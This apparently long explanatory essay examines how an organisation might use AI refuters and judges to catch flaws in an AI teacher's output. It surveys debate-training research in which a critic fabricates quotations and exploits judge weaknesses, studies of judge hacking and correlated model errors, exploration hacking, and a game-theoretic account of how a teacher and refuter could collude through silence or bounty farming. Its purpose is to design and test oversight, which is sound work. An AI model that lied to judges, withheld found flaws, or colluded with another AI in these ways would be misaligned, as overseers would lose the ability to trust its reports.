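The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Bob then mostly bluffed, making up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accusing her of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply kept the judge more reliable and raised Alice's accuracy nearly to the level she reached with the normal judge and no reply. The researchers found no benefit from a reply in preliminary experiments with the normal judge. In the planning office, a judge who can't work out the answer alone is closer to the weakened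 one, which is another reason to let the teacher respond.

In a post about the work, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team compares Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney and accepts that he may lie, because his job is to make Alice better. Once training ends, they keep only Alice's first answer, so nobody will rely on Bob's criticism.

The planning office intends to act on the refutation, so a refuter that lies to win is useless to it, even if the lies would make the teacher more careful. DeepMind's result supports using a rival to train a teacher more than it supports using the trained rival afterwards to check what the teacher says.

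DeepMind also used the correct answers to try to train a more truthful Bob. When they rewarded him for saying whether a solution was right, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to persuade. Finding a flaw and convincing the judge of it are evidently separate skills, so an office that measured only successful refutations would underestimate its refuter's ability to find flaws.

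### The cost of a word limit

These results all depend on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers conclude that a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it.

They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and cut the reward in proportion to any excess. All three limits kept training stable. At 150 words Bob became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated, though Alice's accuracy held up.

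The limit also restricts sound criticism. The hospital objection fits into 150 words, but an objection to a rule about a national electricity grid might need several pages to explain how one failure leads to another. The team worries that the limit could stop Bob from explaining a subtle flaw and cause the judge to miss it.

Limiting length also addresses only one of the judge's weaknesses. A refuter trained for longer may find others, and the office would have to notice each one before writing a rule against it. Testing the refuter with a second judge would help only against tricks that don't fool both judges.

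### Did training the critic make the difference?

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, and their critic misled the judge more. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they got a more accurate solver but also a critic that exploits the judge with spurious critiques. The critic learned to condemn both right and wrong solutions in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it would agree with the solution in the first and denounce it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply.

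The solver could still improve because training compares several solutions to the same problem. Even if the judge rejects most of them, it may reject the better ones less often, and the solver learns from that difference. A planning office needs to know whether to keep a particular concept, so it can't use a judge that rejects most of what it sees.

The DeepMind researchers think much of the disagreement comes from how skilled each model was at the start. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could already solve and assess well, and limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. The DeepMind model still had a lot to learn about solving problems and criticising solutions.

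A critic that faces mostly correct solutions has few true objections to make, so it can win regularly only by making false ones. A refuter would be in a similar position if only 5% of taught concepts were flawed. Planting flaws in another 20% would give it more chances to earn its reward honestly during training, although no experiment has tested this.

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment asked whether the critic needs to improve at all. Training models is expensive, so they used a substitute for training that leaves the models unchanged. For each question, they collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and had a judge score the results. They then calculated what would happen if each side drew several of its attempts at random and used the one that did best with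 the judge.

If a side draws $n$ times from $N$ attempts, putting each one back, it ends up using the attempt ranked $j$ from the bottom with probability

$$\left(\frac{j}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{j-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the chance that every draw ranks $j$ or lower, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below $j$. With 50 attempts, the top-ranked attempt has a 2% chance of being selected from one draw and an 18% chance from ten. Raising $n$ therefore has a similar effect to more training.

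The main experiment used 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Picking the solutions the judge liked best made the solver less accurate on programming. Adding a critic with ordinary instructions fixed this. Also picking the critic's best attempts barely changed the solver's accuracy further in any of the three subjects. Adding a reply helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs.

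| Study | How the critic improved | Effect on the solver | Effect on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Training, with a word limit | Slightly higher peak, and no later collapse | Reliable for longer than without a critic |
| Wells and colleagues | Training | More accurate | Rejected more correct solutions |
| Arcadia Alignment | Selection of its most successful critiques | More accurate once there was a critic; no clear gain from improving it | Less overfitting on programming and proofs once there was a critic |

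The DeepMind team drew the opposite conclusion about fixed critics. In their preliminary runs, training Alice against one worked no better than training her without a critic, and sometimes worse. Both results could be right. Selection can only pick out behaviour the solver already shows fairly often, whereas training can teach it new behaviour, including ways around a critic whose objections are always the same. Selection also works on one question at a time, so it can't show whether a trick learned on one question spreads to others.

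DeepMind's data suggest that tricks for winning a judge's approval carry over easily to new problems. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, a model rewarded for correct answers did clearly worse on new problems, but a model rewarded for the judge's approval lost much less of its ability to win it. This may be because a model can exploit a flaw in the judge on almost any question, while a mathematical technique applies to only some.

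Limitations of the Arcadia experiment could have hidden a benefit from a better critic. The researchers used few questions, and their estimates became noisier as they applied stronger selection. They also turned off the models' private reasoning to save money. The critic often raised several objections in public and withdrew them before finding the real error, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it.

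### How quickly can training fool a judge?

Judge hacking could happen because the trained model becomes more capable than its judge, or because some judges are easy to fool from the start, whichever model they are judging. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tried to distinguish these explanations by training two small language models on school arithmetic problems with judges of different sizes. The study had no critic, so it is about a teacher trained to win approval, but a refuter would be under the same pressure.

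The judges' approval rose much more than the models' ability. Under one judge, a model's acceptance rate on new problems went from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Most of the wrong answers that fooled the judges were fluent and looked normal. In one, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge in the main comparison accepted it.

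Before training, Wang measured each judge's quality as the probability that it would score a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one (the AUC). The table shows four of the twelve pairings, all with models from the Qwen2.5 family. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Trained model | Judge | Judge's AUC before training | Steps until half fooled | Wrong answers accepted, before and late in training |
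|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.740 | 19 | 45% → 99% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.844 | 26 | 27% → 86% |
| 1.5 | 7 | 0.873 | 90 | 22% → 54% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.885 | about 190 (most runs ended first) | 16% → 47% |

"Half fooled" means that the judge had come to accept half of the wrong answers it would originally have caught. The main test is the comparison between the second and third rows. By Wang's measure, the judge in the second row had a larger advantage over the model it was judging than the judge in the third row did, yet the model fooled it 3.5 times sooner. If the size of the advantage determined how long a judge lasted, the judge in the second row should have lasted at least as long as the one in the third.

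Across the twelve pairings, judges with a higher AUC were less deeply fooled (rank correlation −0.69). But twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the model they judged, so we can learn little from these results about a judge who is much weaker than the AIs, which is the case the planning office has to worry about.

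Even the best judge in the table went from accepting one in six wrong answers to accepting almost half. A good score before training therefore doesn't show that a judge will stay reliable throughout it. An office that has planted flaws to test with could use them to recheck the judge at intervals, and stop training when its verdicts get worse.

### When a few wrong verdicts do a lot of damage

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much debaters can learn from a judge's verdicts. Cases arrive one at a time. A proposer predicts the answer to each, the proposer and a responder exchange arguments, and the judge announces which answer the exchange supports. The debaters never see the true answer. They have a list of rules the judge might be using, but don't know which one it is.

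Lechner and colleagues define a number $d$, the "debate learning dimension", from a tree of every way the debates could go. They prove that if every verdict follows the judge's rule, two cooperating debaters with a fixed strategy can guarantee at most $d$ mistakes (predictions that differ from the truth), however many cases arrive, and that no such strategy can guarantee fewer.

The debaters may do worse if they oppose each other. In one of the paper's examples, everyone knows that the answer to every ordinary case is no. The answer to one special case is unknown, and the judge announces it whatever the debaters say. In each ordinary case, the proposer must choose between an argument that proves the answer is no and one that lets the responder win a verdict of yes. Which argument proves the answer varies from case to case without any pattern.

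Cooperating debaters would predict no for the ordinary cases and remember the judge's verdict on the special one, so they would make at most one mistake. Opposed debaters try to win verdicts. The proposer can't tell which argument is the good one, so the best it can guarantee is to lose no more than half the time on average. A proposer that guesses afresh whenever the special case comes up meets that guarantee, but if the case came up 100 times, it would make about 50 mistakes.

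The example shows that a debater can meet the best possible guarantee on winning without learning what the debate was supposed to teach it. It doesn't show that opponents can never learn, because a sensible proposer would remember the answer.

The paper's other main result concerns judges who sometimes get it wrong. If $k$ verdicts are wrong, there are learning problems in which even cooperating debaters must make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to $d \times k$. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label for each case, a good method makes about

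$$k + \sqrt{kL} + L$$

mistakes, leaving out constant factors in the last two terms. $L$ is the number that plays the part of $d$ there.

Suppose there are 100,000 cases, the judge is wrong about 2% of them, and both $d$ and $L$ are 10, so $k$ is 2,000. The ordinary learner makes about 2,150 mistakes, or just over 2%, close to the error rate in its labels. With a constant factor of 1, the debaters make 20,000 mistakes, or 20%. Lechner and colleagues also prove that a randomised strategy can keep the average number of mistakes to $16dk$ or fewer for any problem of this kind, but here that limit is 320,000, more than the number of cases.

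The lower limit applies to specially constructed problems, so a real debate may be affected much less. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a judge who is right 98% of the time will produce debaters who are right as often. A refuter trained to win also has an incentive to make the judge err more often.

### What debate training would have to guarantee

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, listed what a developer would have to show before relying on such training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Their example, written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by reporting false results. The argument has four parts:

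1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. Debaters at that equilibrium give wrong answers in no more than a small, known fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low once the system is in use.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

DeepMind collected some evidence on the first part by matching Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. Neither was clearly improving after about 40% of training. But debaters can stop improving without having found their best strategies. Buhl and colleagues are particularly concerned about "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so training never strengthens it. A refuter could do this by never raising a certain kind of objection. Buhl and colleagues suggest several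 tests, such as freezing one debater and training the other further to see whether the results change, but say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking.

The second part requires a debate game that rewards the truth and a judge without serious systematic errors. In its post on the sketch, UK AISI expects a judge's random errors to average out over training and is concerned only about consistent ones. Bob exploited a consistent error when he won with long critiques. Lechner and colleagues' result is also some reason to check whether occasional wrong verdicts are as harmless as the institute expects.

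The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate as its game, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to defeat arguments whose flaw nobody can find. According to the AISI post, this game still lets a debater use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument. Barnes and Christiano countered that trick by questioning a saved copy of the debater. In *When Debate Fails*, an early attempt to train language models on such a game, Guan and Hou report that incentives went wrong even though the rewards closely followed the theory's assumptions.

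To keep the error rate low in use, Buhl and colleagues would keep holding debates about the system's answers and retraining it on the verdicts. The planning office would therefore have to keep paying for a refuter and a judge as long as it used the concept. Buhl and colleagues don't believe that current techniques can support a strong safety argument of this kind.

The fourth part is the hardest to satisfy in the planning office. The sketch allows a small share of wrong answers because it assumes that serious harm would take many of them. The reserve rule could pass unchanged under a guarantee that 98% of verdicts are right, but a single wrong verdict, such as the hospital's, could do serious harm.

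## Do models trained alike miss the same errors?

An office that doubts its refuter can add a second, and AI refuters are cheap enough that it could use five. Suppose each misses 30% of flaws, about the share of planted errors that the leading reviewing systems miss in scientific papers. If their misses are independent, two refuters both miss a flaw 9% of the time ($0.3^2$), and five all miss it 0.24% of the time ($0.3^5$).

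The office gets much less for its money if some flaws are invisible to every refuter it can hire. Such a class of errors is a shared blind spot. Suppose it contains 20% of all flaws, and each refuter misses 12.5% of the rest at random, so that each still misses 30% overall. The share that $n$ refuters all miss is then

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125^n$$

| Refuters | All miss it, if misses are independent | All miss it, with a 20% shared blind spot |
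|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 20% |

Both columns start at 30%, so the office can't tell which column applies by testing a single refuter. If 5% of taught concepts are flawed, a concept that survives one refuter has a 1.6% chance of being flawed. Surviving five refuters lowers that chance to about 0.013% if the misses are independent, but only to 1.0% with the shared blind spot.

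### Programs by people who never met

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. The method is fully effective only if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote, without communicating, a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases.

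*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the program versions were extremely reliable individually, but that two or more failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In a passage that Ganssle quotes on his blog, Knight and Leveson reject independence at the 99% confidence level, but only for the one problem their programmers solved. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they also describe the experiment as a test of a single aspect of N-version programming, so the experiment doesn't show that extra versions are useless.

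Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They gave the original specification to 23 models from several developers and asked each to write one program in Python, one in Rust and one in Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million cases. But two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent.

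Many of the faulty programs contained the same mistake. Part of the task is to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which requires finding the smallest circle that covers them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For example, a circle of radius 5 covers the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13, so these agents' programs would wrongly reject the points for a radius of 6.

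Taking a majority vote within every possible group of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 cases and the worst group on 419. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program in a group made, but kept those that two or three shared. A fault that affects 419 cases in a million has a 92% chance of going undetected in 200 random tests.

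A search for counterexamples has an advantage over a vote because only one searcher has to succeed. None of the programs from OpenAI's Codex agent that passed the tests had any failures, so comparing one of them with a faulty program would have exposed the circle mistake. But nobody could have known beforehand to choose Codex.

Shared failures also seem to be more widespread on unusual cases, which is where a subtle error causes harm. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs written by twelve models, mostly small or older, for 224 problems. On ordinary inputs, 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 72% did.

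Nogueira and colleagues also compared the gain from voting with the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of that possible gain when they came from different models and 24% when they all came from one. Varying the instructions made little difference, even when the researchers asked for unconventional solutions. An office that runs one model under five sets of instructions therefore gets much less variety than it appears to.

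### How alike are the models' mistakes?

Two accurate models will agree most of the time simply because both are right, so a measure of similarity has to subtract that agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, do this for multiple-choice questions with a measure they call CAPA:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

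Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average probability that the two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is that probability for two independent models of the same accuracy. A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, a negative value means that they agree less often, and 1 means complete agreement.

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent, they would both be right 81% of the time and choose the same wrong option 0.3% of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.813. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.46.

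Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also had nine models judge answers from 39 others, and every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% compared with 41% on the multiple-choice version). An AI judge may therefore favour a teacher that resembles it before the refuter has made any argument.

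*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if wrong answers were chosen at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the rate, and sharing a basic architecture added about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. On the smaller leaderboard, a typical difference in one model's accuracy changed the rate by about 5 points, compared with about 2 for a shared developer. So a more accurate refuter from another company may be less independent than the change of company suggests.

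However, the planning office needs to know how often one refuter finds a flaw that the other missed, which isn't quite the rate Kim and colleagues measured. Two models could choose the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, yet rarely be wrong on the same question.

Multiple-choice tests can also make models' errors similar for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as they would if they lacked the same knowledge. Apart from differences in overall skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. Only a marginal pattern remained after Ali removed this effect.

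Reported correlations are higher still in forecasting, which matters here because a taught concept often has to predict events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research that Spiro cites.

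The 0.77 probably overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the same outcome enters both models' errors. If one forecaster gave every question a 30% chance of yes and another gave every question 40%, their errors would have a correlation of exactly 1, even though neither forecast reflected any knowledge of the questions. All three models also overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared weakness.

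### Do newer models differ more?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had to decide, for instance, whether one sentence follows from another. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes the panel is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

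Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above $1/0.39$, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main test, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports similarly that 17 models that answer questions about images were worth 2.5 to 3.6 independent votes.

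The most recent comparison, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), includes models from the second half of 2026. It tested whether they repeat the errors of Jev, a commercial classifier that picks from a list of permitted answers and writes out no reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged the cases behind Jev's 84 most confident errors on seven sets of essays, dialogues and other texts. They repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the 50% expected if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated it 95% of the time.

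This is the strongest sign that differently built models may make the same mistakes, but the "errors" are partly matters of taste. Of the 84 cases, 72 had several human raters, who disagreed on 62 of them. The answers Kohli counts as correct are also majority opinions, from 100 people per item. In both studies, some shared errors may be defensible verdicts that most raters didn't choose.

### What a second refuter adds

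If two refuters each miss a share $m$ of flaws, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports average correlations between models' wrong answers on five sets of mathematics and science questions. The table shows what this formula gives with those correlations when each refuter misses 30% of flaws. The results depend on the untested assumption that missed flaws are as correlated as those wrong answers.

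| Second refuter | Correlation | Both miss | Extra flaws found, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, run again | 0.68 | 23% | 7 |
| Another model from the same family | 0.52 | 20% | 10 |
| A model from a different family | 0.47 | 19% | 11 |
| An independent refuter | 0 | 9% | 21 |

The best model to use as a refuter is one from a different family, but it finds only about half as many extra flaws as an independent refuter would.

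The correlation between two refuters doesn't show how many more flaws a larger group would catch. In the opening example, where 20% of flaws are invisible to everyone, the correlation is 0.58. It would also be 0.58 if 42% of flaws were hard, each refuter had a 71% chance of missing any hard one, and every refuter caught the rest. In that case, five refuters would miss 7.5% of flaws and ten would miss 1.3%, so it would be worth adding more.

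Testing a large panel directly takes many known flaws. To show with 95% confidence that five refuters together miss no more than 0.24% of flaws, the office would need about 1,230 known flaws, and the panel would have to find every one. Butler and Finelli raised the same difficulty at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, where they argued that experiments can't justify assuming independence when failure rates are extremely low.

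### Errors that fool several judges at once

The models in these comparisons were not trying to get their errors accepted. A teacher trained to win approval may learn to make the kinds of errors that judges miss, and those errors can also fool judges that weren't used in its training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school arithmetic problems. The model wrote several answers to each problem, judged them without seeing the correct one, and learned to prefer those it had accepted. Its approval rate for its own answers rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

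Zhou then showed the answers to other judges that had played no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (Qwen, 4 billion parameters) | 65% | 91% |
| Larger Qwen model (14 billion) | 57% | 77% |
| Llama (8 billion) | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma (12 billion) | 76% | 92% |
| Small Qwen, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 44% | 55% |

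The panel in the last row rejected an answer if any one of its members objected, yet it still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. That figure comes from the most favourable of three runs, and the average was 65%. Correlation among the judges explains only part of this failure. If the three had erred independently at their individual rates, they would still have unanimously accepted 47% of the wrong answers. The larger problem was that each judge, whatever its family, had become easy to fool.

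Using the panel as the training reward didn't help either. The model learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the panel accepted 73% of its wrong answers. The share of wrong answers accepted by the larger Qwen judge, which wasn't part of that reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

Changing the procedure worked much better than changing the judge. When Zhou told the small Qwen judge to recompute each answer and reject it if uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong ones. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, even though the answer under review was visible throughout. The judge could solve 93% of these problems by itself, but seeing someone else's answer had evidently kept it from doing so.

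These results come from one author's experiments with small models on mostly easy problems. Zhou also kept the trained model's accuracy low by making it answer without its usual reasoning. When the model could reason at length, the gap between the judge's approval rate and the model's accuracy was about 9 to 13 percentage points, compared with 74 in the main experiment. In a repeat with a Gemma model, the effect appeared in three of five runs.

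The remedy also needs a judge that can solve the case. A judge that first commits to its own answer accepts a wrong one only if it independently makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. On programming tasks, committing first helped the larger judges but made the smallest one worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

The planning office would get less from this method than Zhou's arithmetic judge did. An arithmetic problem has many wrong answers, so two wrong solvers will often disagree. But a plan is either reserve-dependent or not, so when the teacher misjudges one, any judge that also gets it wrong will agree with the teacher. Committing to a verdict first stops the judge from copying the teacher, but if neither thinks of the fuel depot, both will still clear the hospital.

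### Counting the flaws that nobody found

If two refuters search the same set of concepts separately, we can estimate how many flaws both missed from the overlap between their findings. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark and release the fish from one catch, then see how many turn up in a second. Inspectors use it to count defects, and *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes the records they need, which are the number of defects that only one inspector found, counted for each inspector, and the number that both found.

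Suppose one refuter finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second refuter found 6 of the first one's 12, so it seems to find about half of all flaws. Its own 10 are then about half of the total, which must be around 20:

$$\hat N = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

Between them the refuters found 16 different flaws, so about four remain.

The estimate assumes that a flaw one refuter finds is no easier for the other to find than any other flaw. A shared blind spot breaks that assumption, but the records don't show it. If there were five more flaws that neither refuter could see, the office would still record 12, 10 and 6 and estimate 20, when the true total was 25. The records would be the same if both refuters had seen those five flaws and kept quiet about them.

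With the miss rates from the opening example, two refuters would each find 70 of 100 flaws, and both would find about 61 of the same ones. The estimated total would be 80 flaws. Together the refuters would have found about 79 different flaws, so the office would think one flaw remained when 21 did.

A third refuter can correct some underestimates. If the missing flaws are just hard to find, it will probably find about six new ones, and the office will realise that its estimate was too low. If they lie in a blind spot that the refuters share, it will find about one, which will seem to confirm that the search is nearly complete.

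The estimate can also be too high. If one refuter looks mainly at suppliers and the other at staffing, they will share few findings even if together they have found nearly every flaw. With one flaw in common instead of six, the formula gives 120.

The office has to make sure it records the flaws that both refuters find. If a bounty pays only the first refuter to report a flaw, the other has no reason to report it again, so the records will understate the overlap. Each refuter should submit its findings before seeing the other's, and the judge should confirm the findings before anyone counts them. Planted errors, the other way to estimate what a refuter misses, have the same gap.

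### Finding a refuter with different blind spots

Hiring a refuter from another developer is the easiest remedy, and the evidence suggests that it gives a modest improvement. The office should choose on the basis of measured disagreement, not company name. Among the pairs of models that Nogueira and colleagues tested, the one whose failures overlapped least achieved 69% of the possible gain from voting with five programs, well above the 44% average. But no combination they tried was more reliable than the best single model, so a poor refuter isn't worth adding just because it is different. (That comparison is harsher on voting than on a search, where a weak refuter can't outvote a strong one.)

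Different training data might do more, if shared training material causes the shared errors. Spiro suggests overlapping internet text, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as causes, but couldn't separate their effects. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) gives some support to training material as a cause. When four language models described features of 300 writing systems, they largely agreed on which features they reported too often, with an average correlation of 0.91.

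None of these studies trained a refuter on deliberately different material, so the size of any benefit is unknown. Choosing a refuter from a different developer doesn't guarantee different training data. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Decider, a Perplexity classifier whose published training code uses an OpenAI model to label artificial examples. The other models repeated 86.5% of Decider's most confident errors. The planning office could at least give its refuter documents the teacher never used, such as accident reports and supply contracts, which are more likely than general text to mention a shared depot.

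A formal tool can find flaws that every model would miss, if someone has built the right check into it. For instance, a program could list everything that each reserve depends on and flag any item that appears twice. It would find the hospital's depot without any knowledge of fuel, but would miss it if the contractor's agreement wasn't in the database.

The office should treat a confirmed counterexample from a tool as decisive, however many models approved the concept. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes panels of seven AI judges in which the result of a separate check replaced one judge's vote. All the gains in accuracy came from close votes. In the main experiment, only 199 of the panel's 569 errors were on close votes, so changing one vote couldn't correct the other 370. A shared blind spot tends to produce a lopsided majority for the wrong answer, which one vote can't overturn.

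Human refuters may be worth hiring even if they find fewer flaws than AI ones. *PRISM* (2026) found that some AI reviewers caught more of the critical flaws in scientific papers than human reviewers with limited time. But Kohli's measure suggests that people's errors overlap less. On similar items, the human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes and the AI panel to 2.2 to 2.5. Suppose five AI refuters leave 20% of flaws undiscovered, and a person finds only 30% of all flaws, but also 30% of those the AIs missed. Adding that person cuts the undiscovered share to 14%, while adding more AIs that miss the same flaws would leave it at 20%.

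People may make the same errors as the models, though. According to Spiro, human forecasters' errors across five topics before ChatGPT's release were much like the models' later errors, perhaps because the models learned from what people had written. Five topics are too few to be sure. Knight and Leveson's students worked without AI, and their programs also failed on some of the same inputs. A hospital engineer or a fuel buyer is a better choice than another planner, because their work has taught them about failures that planners rarely write about.

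The office can learn which refuters complement each other by keeping a private file of every flaw that its current refuters missed and that came to light later, through a failed plan or an outsider's complaint. It should test each new candidate on that file as well as on ordinary flaws. A candidate that finds half the flaws in the file catches errors the current refuters miss, even if its overall detection rate is the lowest in the group.

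## Could the teacher and the refuter collude?

A refuter may notice the hospital's shared fuel depot and report nothing. This looks the same to the planning office as a shared blind spot, because the reserve rule goes unrefuted either way. But a colluding refuter sees the flaw, or would see it if it looked, and both AIs earn more when it doesn't report it.

The office can test whether the refuter failed to find a flaw or kept quiet about it by changing the refuter's incentives. It could give a fresh copy of the refuter the same concepts under another teacher's name, with the same time to search and twice the bounty. A model that can't recognise shared suppliers will miss them again. If the detection rate jumps, incentives caused some of the earlier silence. The office would have to compare rates over many concepts, since a single search can succeed or fail by luck.

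### When silence pays both players

In DeepMind's debate training, the solver's and the critic's rewards always added up to 1. Colluding could give one of them more only by giving the other less, so no agreement would benefit both. Repeating the game doesn't change this, because their rewards over ten rounds total 10 however they play.

A bounty paid by an outsider can remove that protection. Suppose the office pays a teacher 100 for each accepted concept and nothing for a refuted one, and pays a refuter 80 for each refutation. Together, the two AIs receive 100 if the refuter ignores a flaw and 80 if it reports it. In a single round, the refuter will still report the flaw, because otherwise the teacher would keep the whole 100, so the pair needs some way to share the gain in order to collude.

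Swapping roles provides one. Suppose two models each teach one flawed concept per cycle and each review the other's. If both keep quiet, each earns 100 per cycle. If both attack, each loses the 100 for its own concept and earns 80 for refuting the other's. A model that attacks while its partner keeps quiet earns 180 in that cycle, but its partner can see the attack and will attack in every later cycle. Let $\delta$ be the weight a model gives to the next cycle compared with the present one. Breaking the truce gains 80 now and loses 20 in each later cycle, so the truce holds if

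$$80 \le 20\left(\delta + \delta^2 + \delta^3 + \cdots\right) = \frac{20\,\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which requires $\delta$ to be at least 0.8. In general, the threshold is the bounty divided by the payment for an accepted concept.

For an AI, $\delta$ may simply be the chance of meeting the same partner again. In this example, the truce would collapse if there were a more than 20% chance of replacing one of the two models after each cycle.

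Truces are harder to keep when flaws are rare. If only 5% of concepts are flawed, mutual silence is worth an average of 1 per cycle instead of 20, but a refuter that has found a flaw can still earn 80 by reporting it, so the threshold rises to about 0.99.

Truces are easier to sustain when searching for flaws reduces a model's reward. Suppose again that each model has one flawed concept per cycle, and that a search takes 10 from the searcher's reward and finds half of the flaws. Breaking the truce now gains an average of only 30, while a return to mutual attack still lowers each model's reward by 20 per cycle, partly because both have to search again. The threshold drops to 0.6.

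### Farming the bounty

The table assumes that searching is free and that the two models take turns as teacher and refuter. Under those assumptions, a bounty of 100 or more removes the gain from silence. But a bounty above 100 gives the models a reason to strike the opposite bargain, in which the teacher supplies flaws that are easy to find, the refuter collects the bounties, and the two then swap roles.

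| Bounty | Bargain that pays | Earnings per model per cycle, with the bargain and without | Weight on the next cycle needed to sustain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Silence about flaws | 100, 50 | 0.50 |
| 80 | Silence about flaws | 100, 80 | 0.80 |
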